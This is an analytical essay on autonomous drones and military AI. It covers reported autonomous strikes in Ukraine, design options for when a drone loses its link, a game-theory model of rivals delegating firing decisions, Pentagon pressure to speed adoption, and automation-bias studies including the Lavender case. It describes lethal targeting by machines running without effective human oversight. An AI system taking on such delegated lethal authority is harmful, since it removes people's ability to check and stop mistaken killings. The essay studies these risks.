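Even with a perfect link, an armed force may have more drones than people to fly them. Military Times reported that Ukraine recorded 819,737 drone hits on video in 2025, or about 2,250 a day. If one flight in five succeeds, pilots have to make more than 11,000 flights a day to achieve that many hits. This is only a rough estimate, because some drones can strike more than once per flight.

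Roboticists have a formula for the number of machines one person can run, which they call the fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed it in the early 2000s:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without its operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before leaving it alone again. Suppose a drone can fly by itself for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the operator can attend to five others for 20 seconds each, so he can run six drones. In combat, the same drone may meet jamming, smoke or a moving target and need help much sooner. If its neglect time falls to 20 seconds, the operator can run only two drones.

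These numbers are upper limits. An operator who switches to another drone must first work out where it is and what its camera is showing. If that takes 5 seconds each time, the interaction time rises to 25 seconds, and the fan-out falls from six to five in the calm case. In combat it falls from two to 1.8, which in practice means one drone. The formula also assumes that the drones need attention in turn. If six drones reach a convoy together, the last waits 100 seconds, and the convoy may have gone by then.

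If one person runs 20 drones and each needs 20 seconds of attention, each drone must fly alone for 380 seconds while the operator attends to the other 19. If the drones can fly alone for only 20 seconds, the operator has about one second for each, which is enough to press a key but not to examine a target. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised this problem at a congressional hearing, Military Times reported. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm.

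A shortage of operators is a weaker reason than jamming for delegating the decision to fire. Flying and searching take up most of a pilot's time, and software can do both while a person approves each strike. If a drone finds a possible target once every ten minutes and a person needs 20 seconds to judge it, the formula gives 31 drones per operator. The real number would be lower because targets often appear in clusters, but one person could still do the work of several pilots and make every decision to fire. This works only while the drones can send pictures back, so an enemy with good jammers can prevent it.

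### The June report: ten drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026, news spread that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human in the loop. New Scientist published the first report on 10 June, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The claim came from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke to journalists at an event in London.

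Kokhanovskyy was describing a test from about two years earlier, detailed in Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. Ten quadcopters flew for about ten minutes, covering three to five kilometres, towards a stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to destroy everything their software recognised in the area. The operators received no video and could not intervene. The testers later sent piloted drones over the area and saw several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

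The piloted drones later showed only bodies and a truck, and the public knows of these second-hand. Шподарева (2026) reports in *Без оператора і без зв’язку* that Kokhanovskyy was not at the test. According to PCW Plus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, his present company took no part in it either, though he says he has first-hand information. There is no video of the attack. People inferred that the ten drones killed the soldiers from what the piloted drones showed, but artillery and ordinary drones were also killing people on that front. The date is also uncertain. Главком places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits 2023 better than 2024.

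Some later accounts left out these doubts. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) presents the killings as fact in its headline. Homeland Security News Wire retold the story without mentioning that the test was two years old. Small Wars Journal was more careful in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), noting that Kyiv had not confirmed the story.

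Better support came in August from Mykhailo Fedorov, who had run the digital ministry in 2024 and had recently lost his post as defence minister. He told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. A minister is better placed to know this than a supplier who wasn't there. But he may have meant the same test, so his statement makes it more likely that the test took place but doesn't necessarily add a second case.

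It is also unclear how large a part jamming played. Svitan told Komersant that "Terminator" is software that takes over when a drone loses its link, well past the point from which it could fly home. In that case, the pilot had meant to keep control. In Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones switched over as planned once they reached the area, so the people who launched the ten quadcopters had given up control before take-off.

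Ukraine officially requires a person to identify and confirm the target. Kokhanovskyy said that this rule had prevented wider use of the technology, and that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on AI in the final stage of an interception, but the ministry tested AI in that stage in its September trial, so the rule must instead ban software from choosing the target. There are evidently exceptions, since Fedorov also said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

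### The July report: a gas station in Zaporizhzhia

More physical evidence exists about the gas station strike of 6 July, which killed three civilians. The first local reports did not mention autonomy. That evening, RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) reported two people dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy.

This type of drone, the Molniya, had already been under suspicion for a few days. Its makers build it cheaply from plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. On 1 July Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported an attack by a Molniya that had no control antenna. He soon warned that Russia was using an autonomous version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors no longer offered protection, according to 24 Канал's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*. Many detectors pick up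 a drone's radio signals, so they miss a drone that sends none. This gives an attacker another reason to do without a link.

Kramer's article in August linked the deaths to the autonomous version. Ukrainian investigators had examined wreckage from the fatal strike and from other attacks on the city. Besides noting the missing antennas, they found cameras and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was unencrypted, so they could see images of the terrain for navigation and code listing the kinds of objects the drone was to attack, such as propane tanks. The drone had flown in a group of about six, and air defence officials had picked up no radio signals from any of them.

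The reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia identified the model from the pictures. But as Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The public has only the word of Ukrainian officials about that drone, although the two unexploded drones make their account more believable.

The best evidence that software chose the target is the list of objects in the code, but outsiders know of that list only from the officials' description. The missing antenna rules out a pilot controlling the drone by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The camera, the computer and the terrain images could all have been for navigation alone.

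The drone never reached the propane tanks, so the claim that it was heading for them is also an inference. Tom's Hardware reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. If that is right, the three died because of a navigation error on the way to a gas station that Russian operators had chosen, not because of which object the software chose there. A pilot with a live picture might have cleared the building, but he might then have hit the gas station with people in it.

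Jamming may explain why both sides want such drones, but it did not take the decision away from anyone in the July attack, because the drone was built without an antenna and had no radio link to jam. The people who launched it had already decided that nobody would be able to stop it.

### What should happen when the link fails

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy, because a drone that needs a pilot is useless once it loses contact with one. But ARI also objects that nobody can recall an autonomous drone that has lost its link, so the human check disappears when a mistake is hardest to undo.

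Jamming makes the objection stronger. The link usually fails near the target, where the camera has the clearest view and a pilot would be most likely to notice a child or a Red Cross sign. If a drone switches to choosing its own targets whenever it loses its link, the enemy can also trigger that switch by jamming it. A town that jams incoming drones to protect its residents could then have drones overhead that no one controls.

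Some experts Kramer mentions reply that artillery may be worse. A shell can't be recalled either, and it falls without any check on what is below, while a drone with a camera can check its target before it strikes. This is a good argument when the choice is between a drone and a shell aimed at the same trench. It is weaker for a drone that searches a wide area, because gunners know roughly where their shell will land, but the drone's operators don't know what it will find.

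Another response is to pre-authorise attacks only in a small area and for a short time, and the Red Cross wants the law to require such limits. For this to work, the drone must know where it is, even if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, and the area must stay empty of civilians. In ten minutes, a person can walk about 800 metres, and a car at 50 km/h can travel more than 8 km. Such limits therefore work better for a stretch of trenches than for a town with open roads.

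Designers can also make the drone turn back or abort when the link fails. This keeps the decision with a person, but it lets a jammer stop the attack. Reserving energy for the return also halves the drone's range, so one that can fly 20 km can only attack targets within 10 km. If it loses the link farther out, it can only land, crash or disarm itself. A failed attack is usually a small loss when a cheap drone is hunting trucks, but a much larger one when the target is a gun shelling the pilot's own side.

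Terminal guidance allows a compromise in which the drone continues if the pilot had marked a target before the link failed, and aborts otherwise. This preserves much of the gain in hit rate because it covers the last stretch of the flight, where jamming is worst. The pilot's information may still be out of date, so the rule also needs a limit on how long a lock remains valid. With a limit of 15 seconds, a drone flying at 25 metres per second could cover the last 375 metres alone, but not a full kilometre.

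Fibre-optic control avoids the choice by keeping the pilot connected. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries the picture and the commands. Neither radio noise nor the horizon blocks the signal, so the pilot can watch until impact. But the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can go. Fibre-optic control also does little for a shortage of pilots, because someone still has to fly each drone.

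## Fear of the faster opponent, and pressure inside armed forces

Fear that an enemy will let machines decide when to fire, and win because of it, can lead a force to delegate the decision even when its own officers would rather keep it. American officials have had this fear for at least ten years. A force has more trouble confirming such a threat than confirming that jammers are cutting its radio links or that it has too few pilots.

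### The argument for matching the enemy

Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017, gave the best-known version of the argument. In a speech in December 2015, he spoke of operating at "machine speed". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, describes this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) as a way to get inside an opponent's decision loop. It applies Boyd's idea about quicker pilots to software.

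In March 2016, Work went further. He promised that the United States "will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision" (Altmann and Sauer, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, 2017). He made an exception for things that move faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would have to decide how to compete.

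The promise therefore depended on what the rival did. The exception covered more than Work's two examples, because a missile in its last mile also moves faster than people can react. Altmann and Sauer take him to mean that the race for speed will inexorably lead to delegation. Work himself was less definite, saying that officials had not fully figured the problem out.

Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, argued in 2023 that requiring a human decision for each attack could make the difference between winning and losing, and that America's opponents would not limit themselves in this way.

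Some Chinese military writers expect much the same. They use the phrase "battlefield singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds and people have to leave tactical decisions to machines. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese armed forces, popularized the phrase in Washington with a 2017 report of that name. The singularity is a forecast by officers and academics, and doesn't show that the Chinese government has decided to give up human control. But American planners may read it as a sign of what China intends, and Chinese planners may read Work and Kendall the same way.

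The argument holds only if faster decisions win fights and those fights affect the outcome of the war. The rival must also be likely to delegate, and the machine's mistakes must do less harm than being slower would.

### A game with two players

A simple game illustrates how fear of a rival and the harm from mistakes interact, though its numbers don't measure anything real.

Two equally strong sides each choose whether to keep people deciding or to delegate to machines. Neither knows what the other will choose. The table shows the results for one side, and higher numbers are better. The other side faces the same table.

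| | Rival keeps people deciding | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep people deciding** | 3 | 0 |
| **Delegate** | 4 − c | 2 − c |

The letter c stands for the expected harm from machine errors to the side that delegates. This might include its own aircraft shot down, civilians killed or an attack that nobody intended. If both sides delegate, neither is faster. Each gets 2 instead of 3, even before subtracting c, because both have less time to stop a crisis from getting worse.

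If the rival keeps people deciding, delegating is better when 4 − c is more than 3, which means c is below 1. If the rival delegates, delegating is better when 2 − c is more than 0, which means c is below 2. This gives three different games, depending on how damaging the errors are.

If c is below 1, each side does better by delegating, whatever the other does. At c = 0.5, both delegate and get 1.5 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept people in charge. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to delegate doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

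If c is between 1 and 2, each side does best by doing what the other does. At c = 1.5, a side that delegates alone gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by holding back. If its rival delegates, it gets 0.5 by delegating too and 0 by holding back. This is an assurance game, in which both sides would willingly keep people deciding when to fire if each were confident enough that the other would do the same.

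If c is above 2, a side does better to keep people deciding when to fire, whether or not its rival delegates. At c = 2.5, a side that delegates gets a payoff of 1.5 instead of 3 if its rival does not delegate, and −0.5 instead of 0 if its rival does.

How sure is sure enough in the assurance game? Let p be the probability that the rival delegates. At c = 1.5, the expected results are:

keep people deciding: 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 3p

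delegate: 2.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 2.5 − 2p

The two are equal when p is 0.5, so a side delegates once it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. For other values of c between 1 and 2, the threshold is c − 1. It is 20 per cent for a side that expects a loss of 1.2 from errors, and 80 per cent for one that expects a loss of 1.8.

In this range, two governments can both delegate even though both would prefer to keep people deciding. An intelligence report that raises p from 40 to 60 per cent is enough to cause this, even if no one has built a better weapon. If both governments receive such a report, both delegate and get 0.5 each instead of 3, and each takes the other's decision as proof that it was right to worry.

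Mistakes about c can do the same damage. Suppose the harm from errors, c, is actually 1.5, but one government has seen some impressive tests and estimates it at 0.8. That government delegates whatever it thinks its rival will do. The rival has the correct figure, but it now gets 0.5 by delegating and nothing by holding back, so it delegates too. If c is actually 2.5 and both governments believe it is 0.8, both delegate and get −0.5 each, which is worse than the zero either would get by being the only one to hold back.

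The two sides can also lose different amounts from a machine's mistakes. A government that cares little about civilian deaths, or about its own soldiers, loses less. This is the most plausible form of Work's worry about a less scrupulous competitor. But such a rival is a reason to delegate only if one's own loss from errors is less than 2; above that, copying the rival makes matters worse.

Real armed forces can decide case by case, and they can change their minds. If the game repeats, both sides can keep holding back even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if each can see what the other did last time and the first round doesn't decide the war. At c = 0.5, a side that delegates while its rival holds back gains 0.5 in the first round. If the rival then delegates for good, the first side loses 1.5 in every later round.

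### Guesses about the rival and about the machine

Satellite photographs can show how many aircraft and missiles a country has, but not whether a person or a machine decides when they fire. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may look identical and may differ only by a checkbox in the software. Governments therefore have to estimate p from speeches, exercises and stolen documents. An analyst who fears underestimating the threat may assume the worst, which raises the estimate.

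The same problem affects larger judgements about who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, notes that AI is hard to count and often misjudged. Rival governments can therefore reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and a government that fears losing its position may be quick to fight in a crisis, even if the fear is mistaken. James Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) similarly argues that military AI's effect on stability depends as much on what a state thinks the technology can do as on what it can actually do.

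Estimates of c may be wrong in a fairly regular way. Horowitz describes an early period of hype, in which people think a new technology works better than it does and then stop looking for its errors. Later, the technology may improve faster than its reputation, and people trust it too little. In the game, the early hype leads governments to underestimate the cost of errors while the machines are still making many of them.

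Horowitz developed this idea for nuclear weapons and says there is too little evidence to test it. If he is right, the choice to delegate depends more on psychology and how organisations behave than on the technology.

Fear of a race can also make the machines worse. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), there is no AI arms race, but competitors who believe in one may cut corners on testing. A force that skips tests leaves faults in its weapons and loses its best chance of learning about them, so the expected harm from errors rises but the force's estimate of it does not. An article published by CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, went further and argued that the real danger for each country was rushing to deploy unsafe systems, not falling behind. That is too strong as a general rule. If errors do little harm and speed wins battles, the side that falls behind has a real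 problem, and in the game it gets nothing.

### Arms races and crises

*When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article and talk by Horowitz, examines how autonomous weapons would affect deterrence. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he concentrated on two features of these weapons, their potential for faster operation and for less human control over choices on the battlefield. Speed makes a government afraid of losing before it can respond, which is a reason to delegate decisions to machines. Reduced control is a reason not to, because it makes the government afraid of what its own weapons might do.

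Horowitz also considered how uncertain everyone is about what these weapons can do, partly because their programming is opaque. This uncertainty makes both fears harder to settle.

Altmann and Sauer use a Cold War distinction between two kinds of instability. One is an arms race, in which each side's new weapons lead the other to build more. The other is crisis instability, in which the weapons themselves give both sides a reason to attack early.

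Altmann and Sauer expect an arms race because autonomy is easy to copy. A nuclear programme needs ores, centrifuges and a huge state effort. Autonomy mostly needs software, which people can copy or steal, and parts that civilian companies already sell cheaply. The number of countries developing armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and they thought any of these countries could add some autonomy. The first side to delegate can therefore expect only a brief advantage. In the game, it gets 4 − c until the rival catches up, after which both get 2 − c.

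They see several reasons why a government in a crisis might attack first with a swarm of autonomous drones. It would not risk its own soldiers, the drones could be cheap, and the other side would struggle to defend against so many at once. They concede that none of these reasons is new by itself, and that a low price alone doesn't make anyone use a weapon, but they worry that swarms combine all three. Opposing swarms could also start a fight that neither government wanted, if each swarm reacted to the other's movements in fractions of a second.

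Horowitz explains how the fear of a faster opponent could spread from drones to nuclear weapons. A government may think that it could lose a conventional war within hours, before its leaders had time to consider a nuclear response. It might then plan to launch its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, or let lower commanders launch them without asking. People would still make the decision, but they would have less time for judgment where a mistake would be worst.

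He also gives reasons why this may not happen. Countries with nuclear weapons already plan for losing a conventional war. Software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Above all, a government that is sure it could strike back after a nuclear attack has little reason to take such risks. He therefore expects the temptation to be greatest for governments that doubt they could strike back.

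### When delay counts as a risk

People in armed forces also have reasons to hurry that have little to do with any particular enemy. In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, described military AI as a race. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes his call to adopt AI at "wartime speed" and complains that Congress is not moving as fast.

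Hegseth judges that c is small compared with the harm from being slow. That may well be true of software that sorts invoices or summarises reports, but it is less likely for software that selects targets, where an error can kill people. A general instruction to hurry makes it harder to treat these cases differently, because officials in both face the same demand for speed.

Hegseth applied this reasoning to approvals in a memorandum on drone defence, signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates the work. If an office doesn't answer within 30 days, the person who asked must inform Hegseth's staff. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days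 of getting the information they need, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a change has created a new risk.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November, that changed which lawyers handle the reviews but kept the pressure on officials. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

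There are good reasons for this. Unidentified drones had been appearing over American bases, some of them reportedly in coordinated swarms, and equipment to stop them had taken a long time to approve. The memorandum also doesn't change the rules on when troops may use the equipment, and it doesn't let any machine fire that couldn't before. Some of the equipment is passive sensors, which can't shoot.

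Pressure inside armed forces affects the officials who approve or refuse new systems. Suppose an official thinks a new system has a one in ten chance of a serious fault, which would do 50 units of harm. The expected harm from approving it is 5. Holding it back for more tests does 4 units of harm, because bases stay unprotected for longer, so the official should hold it back. Now suppose that refusing also brings paperwork and trouble with superiors, which the official weighs as heavily as 2 units of harm. The total for refusing is then 6, and approving looks better. This pressure changes the decision only in close cases. An official who put the chance of a fault at one in five would still refuse, because the expected harm from approving would be 10.

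The old system may have tipped close cases the other way, toward delay or refusal, because an official who approves a faulty weapon can expect blame, while one whose slow review leaves a base without protection may go unnoticed. If so, Hegseth's rules either partly correct that bias or replace it with the opposite one, depending on how many of the refusals were justified. Signed explanations could help show how many were, provided that somebody reads the reasons and doesn't just count each explanation as an obstacle.

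### Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026, two days after he signed the counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters led by a four-star officer. He assigned a team called Project Agincourt to prepare it, named after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

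The team can influence a good deal before the command exists. According to the National Law Review, the team will recommend where to invest, help set the priorities of the army, navy and other services, and try out a way of buying equipment that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The services keep most of the money. The army moved at once. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a new army command for autonomous systems and told his staff to speed up several kinds of equipment for the 2028 financial year. These include reconnaissance and resupply craft and "autonomous fires", the military term for autonomous weapons such as artillery and rockets. It is unclear from the term whether a person would approve each shot.

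In early December 2026 the Autonomous Warfare Command was still a plan. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a memorandum of 30 November that the command's mission had official approval. They planned to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027.

Reports differ on how much of this needs Congress. Vincent writes that the new command requires a law. The National Law Review explains that the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may need new legislation. West and Strasiser write that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. A Senate committee has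 proposed its own version, with a separate budget and careers for specialists but less power to buy equipment.

The mission that West and Strasiser describe is mainly to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. A force can do that and still have a person approve every attack if it has enough operators and working radio links. The pressure to delegate is indirect. Once officers have careers in autonomous warfare and a headquarters has a budget for it, more people benefit from showing that the systems work. An officer whose promotion depends on fielding a weapon by a set date has a reason to play down its faults.

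But a single command could also set common standards for testing, and Congress would know whom to question when a weapon failed. Knowledge and blame are now spread across many programmes.

*Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, a roboticist's article in Scientific American, attributes much of the push for faster weapons to contractors who hope for large profits, and some of it to commanders who are nervous about falling behind. These motives easily support each other, because a contractor selling a faster weapon has good reason to describe a fast enemy, and a nervous commander is ready to believe in one.

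### Why commanders may resist

Horowitz argues that armed forces also want their weapons to work and like to keep full control of them. He counts the difficulty of testing AI thoroughly among the main obstacles to its use in the American military. Altmann and Sauer, who are far more worried about autonomous weapons than Horowitz, partly agree. A faulty weapon could attack its own side faster than anyone could stop it, which gives commanders a selfish reason to keep a person involved in the decision to fire.

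Such commanders believe, in effect, that c is above 2. Their distrust doesn't extend to all automation. Navies accept guns like the Phalanx, whose fixed rules let a crew predict fairly well what the gun will do. A commander can predict much less about a drone that searches a town for targets.

This resistance may not last. Horowitz mentions that officers who distrust unproven technology could come into conflict with governments that want to adopt it quickly. Hegseth's instructions are an example of political leaders applying this pressure, and they make it harder for officers to resist. Distrust also fades if a weapon works well a hundred times, even if all hundred situations were easy.

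### How much winning depends on speed

Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) opens with "In war, speed kills" and gives the example of a soldier who survives because he draws a split second faster. Speed matters this much in a gunfight, where the bullet arrives almost at once, but less at long range, where the projectile's flight takes up most of the time.

Suppose two ships detect each other at the same moment. A computer on one fires after 0.1 seconds, while the captain of the other takes 5 seconds to decide. Their missiles average 900 metres per second, and one hit puts a ship out of action. If the ships are 30 km apart, the first missile takes about 33 seconds to arrive, so the captain fires about 28 seconds before it hits. Both ships then depend on their defences. If they are 2 km apart, the missile arrives in just over 2 seconds, and the captain never gets to fire.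 With these figures, the quicker decision prevents a reply only when the ships are within about 4.4 km of each other.

Altmann and Sauer expect speed to dominate for unmanned systems in every domain. The example suggests that it would for drones fighting at close range, but often not for ships and aircraft fighting at long range.

If every gain and loss from speed were a fifth as large, a side that delegates alone would get 3.2 − c, its slower rival would get 2.4, and if both delegated, each would get 2.8 − c. Keeping people in charge would then be the better choice, whatever the rival does, once c exceeds 0.4 instead of 2. Officials who exaggerate the value of speed can therefore persuade themselves to delegate even if they are right about the errors and the enemy.

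In *The Digital Maginot Line* (2019), US Army captain Michael Ferguson doubts that winning battles quickly is enough to win wars. He compares faith in autonomous weapons with France's faith in the fortifications that German armies went around in 1940. The United States had nuclear weapons when it fought in Korea and Vietnam, and precision missiles by the time it fought in Fallujah, but he argues that neither changed much for soldiers on the ground or reliably brought the political results their leaders wanted. He also expects rivals with similar technology to cancel out each other's advantage.

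His examples are mostly long wars on land, in which the weaker side could keep fighting after repeated defeats. A naval war might be different, because a country that loses most of its fleet in the first days can't replace it for years. Even so, faster decisions would only help if the fleet was lost because people decided too slowly, not because they had too few missiles or misjudged what the enemy would do.

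### What rivals have in common

In this game, each side has an interest in the other's restraint, whatever it plans to do itself. A side that keeps people deciding gets 3 if its rival does the same and 0 if its rival delegates. A side that delegates gets 2 more if its rival keeps people deciding than if its rival delegates too. The competitive argument depends on one side's loss being the other's gain, which isn't the case here.

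Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, draw on Thomas Schelling, the American economist who helped found the theory of arms control. Schelling argued that enemies can have interests in common, and that one side's loss in war is not always the other's gain. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, limited their missile defences and abolished a whole class of missiles while each remained the other's main enemy.

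In November 2024, as Horowitz notes, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, rather than AI, should keep control of nuclear weapons. This was probably an easy agreement to reach, because a mistaken nuclear launch would do so much harm that a sane government would keep a person in charge even if its rival did not. Each therefore gave up little by agreeing. With drones, many governments may put the harm from errors below 1, and would then be tempted to let machines decide while the other side held back. Where they put it between 1 and 2, an agreement could do more good, since each would keep its word if it expected the other to. But they would need some way to check, and a setting in a drone's software is much easier to hide than a missile.

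## How approval under time pressure stops being a judgment

Two governments could agree that a person must approve every strike, and both comply, even if software in effect chose the targets. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a hearing of the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Military Times reported. She was worried about people who approve a machine's recommendation without enough information or time to challenge it.

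### How checking shrinks

Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour, and a careful check of one target takes five minutes. Five officers could keep up. If only one is on duty, 48 targets are left unchecked after the first hour. That officer can let the backlog grow, ask superiors to slow the software down, or spend only one minute on each target.

Suppose the officer spends one minute on each target and 5 per cent of the targets are mistakes. Over ten hours, he checks 600 targets proposed by the software, 30 of which are mistakes. If a one-minute check catches 20 per cent of mistakes, he catches 6 and approves the other 24. If a careful check catches 90 per cent, it would have caught 27.

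He also overestimates the software's accuracy. He has looked at 600 targets and found 6 mistakes, so the software seems to be right 99 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 95 per cent. Checking less makes the software look more reliable, which makes it seem sensible to check even less. Armies can seldom inspect a building they have bombed in enemy territory, so he may never hear about the 24 mistakes he missed.

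Refusing a target usually takes longer than approving it, because approval may take one click while a refusal may need a written reason and a conversation with a superior. If an officer has one minute per target, a refusal that takes ten minutes uses up the time for checking ten others. An officer with a mild doubt can then approve the target in good conscience, because pursuing the doubt would leave other targets unchecked. Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone equipment creates a similar imbalance by requiring officials to explain a refusal in writing.

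### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it with students in a simplified flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer missed an event, students with the computer responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those with only the gauges. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed the instruction about 65 per cent of the time.

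Despite their professional experience, airline pilots made a similar error in a related study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. Almost all of them shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning that other instruments did not support.

In a 2024 paper, Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, and his colleagues studied simulated decisions to kill. Participants controlled an armed drone. They saw a series of aerial pictures for less than a second each, with symbols marking the people in them as enemies or not. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as showing enemies. A robot gave its own answer, which was in fact random, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. Beforehand, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians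 killed in drone strikes, asked them to treat the task as real, and warned them that the robot could be wrong.

Participants reversed their answer in most cases where the robot disagreed, and in about two-thirds of such cases in the larger of two experiments. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final answers were right only a little more than half the time. Random advice does this much damage because most first answers are already right. Out of 100 first answers, 70 are right, and a random adviser disagrees with 35 of those and with 15 of the 30 wrong ones. If people reverse their answer in two-thirds of these cases, they lose about 23 right answers and gain 10.

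The participants were not necessarily foolish to defer to the robot, since they were unsure what they had seen and their robot partner had apparently seen the same picture. Still, a warning about errors and a reminder of what was at stake were not enough to stop people deferring. The experiments compared different kinds of robot rather than a robot with a human adviser, so they don't show that people would have trusted a person less.

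People also differ in how much they defer. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, using representative samples from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. How much people deferred also depended on the difficulty of the task and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

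This is a problem for armed forces that are introducing such tools quickly, because a short course may take people from distrust to overconfidence. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that targeting and intelligence staff need specialised training as well as general education about AI. The experiment supports the idea that deeper training would help, though it compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

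Few experiments have used military participants. In a 2025 study by Salatino and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*, cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk to bystanders. They worked once without help, once with an AI system that leaned towards attacking and once with one that leaned towards caution. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either system. Cadets are closer to the people who approve strikes than students or the general public are, but they are still beginners, and their decisions in the simulation put no lives at risk.

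An officer who approves targets all day also has superiors waiting for results, and he may see the software succeed hundreds of times. These experiments leave out most of that pressure, and the evidence from real operations comes mainly from anonymous witnesses.

### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers said it scored people there on how likely they were to be militants and, at its peak, marked about 37,000 people as possible targets. *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay by US Army War College professors Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, cites two of these accounts. One officer recalled that the targets never ended. Another said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing as a human except "a stamp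 of approval".

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. At half an hour each, the same list would take about nine years. A large team could shorten this, but somebody would have to pay for it and wait for its results.

The officers said the military approved wide use of the system after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found it about 90 per cent accurate. At that rate, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 wrong ones. The officers also said the 20-second check mainly confirmed that the target was a man. That would catch a woman on the list, but not a man who wasn't a fighter. Even an attentive officer would have approved nearly all the mistakes if he checked nothing else.

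The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently to check that it meets the conditions of international law and Israel's own rules.

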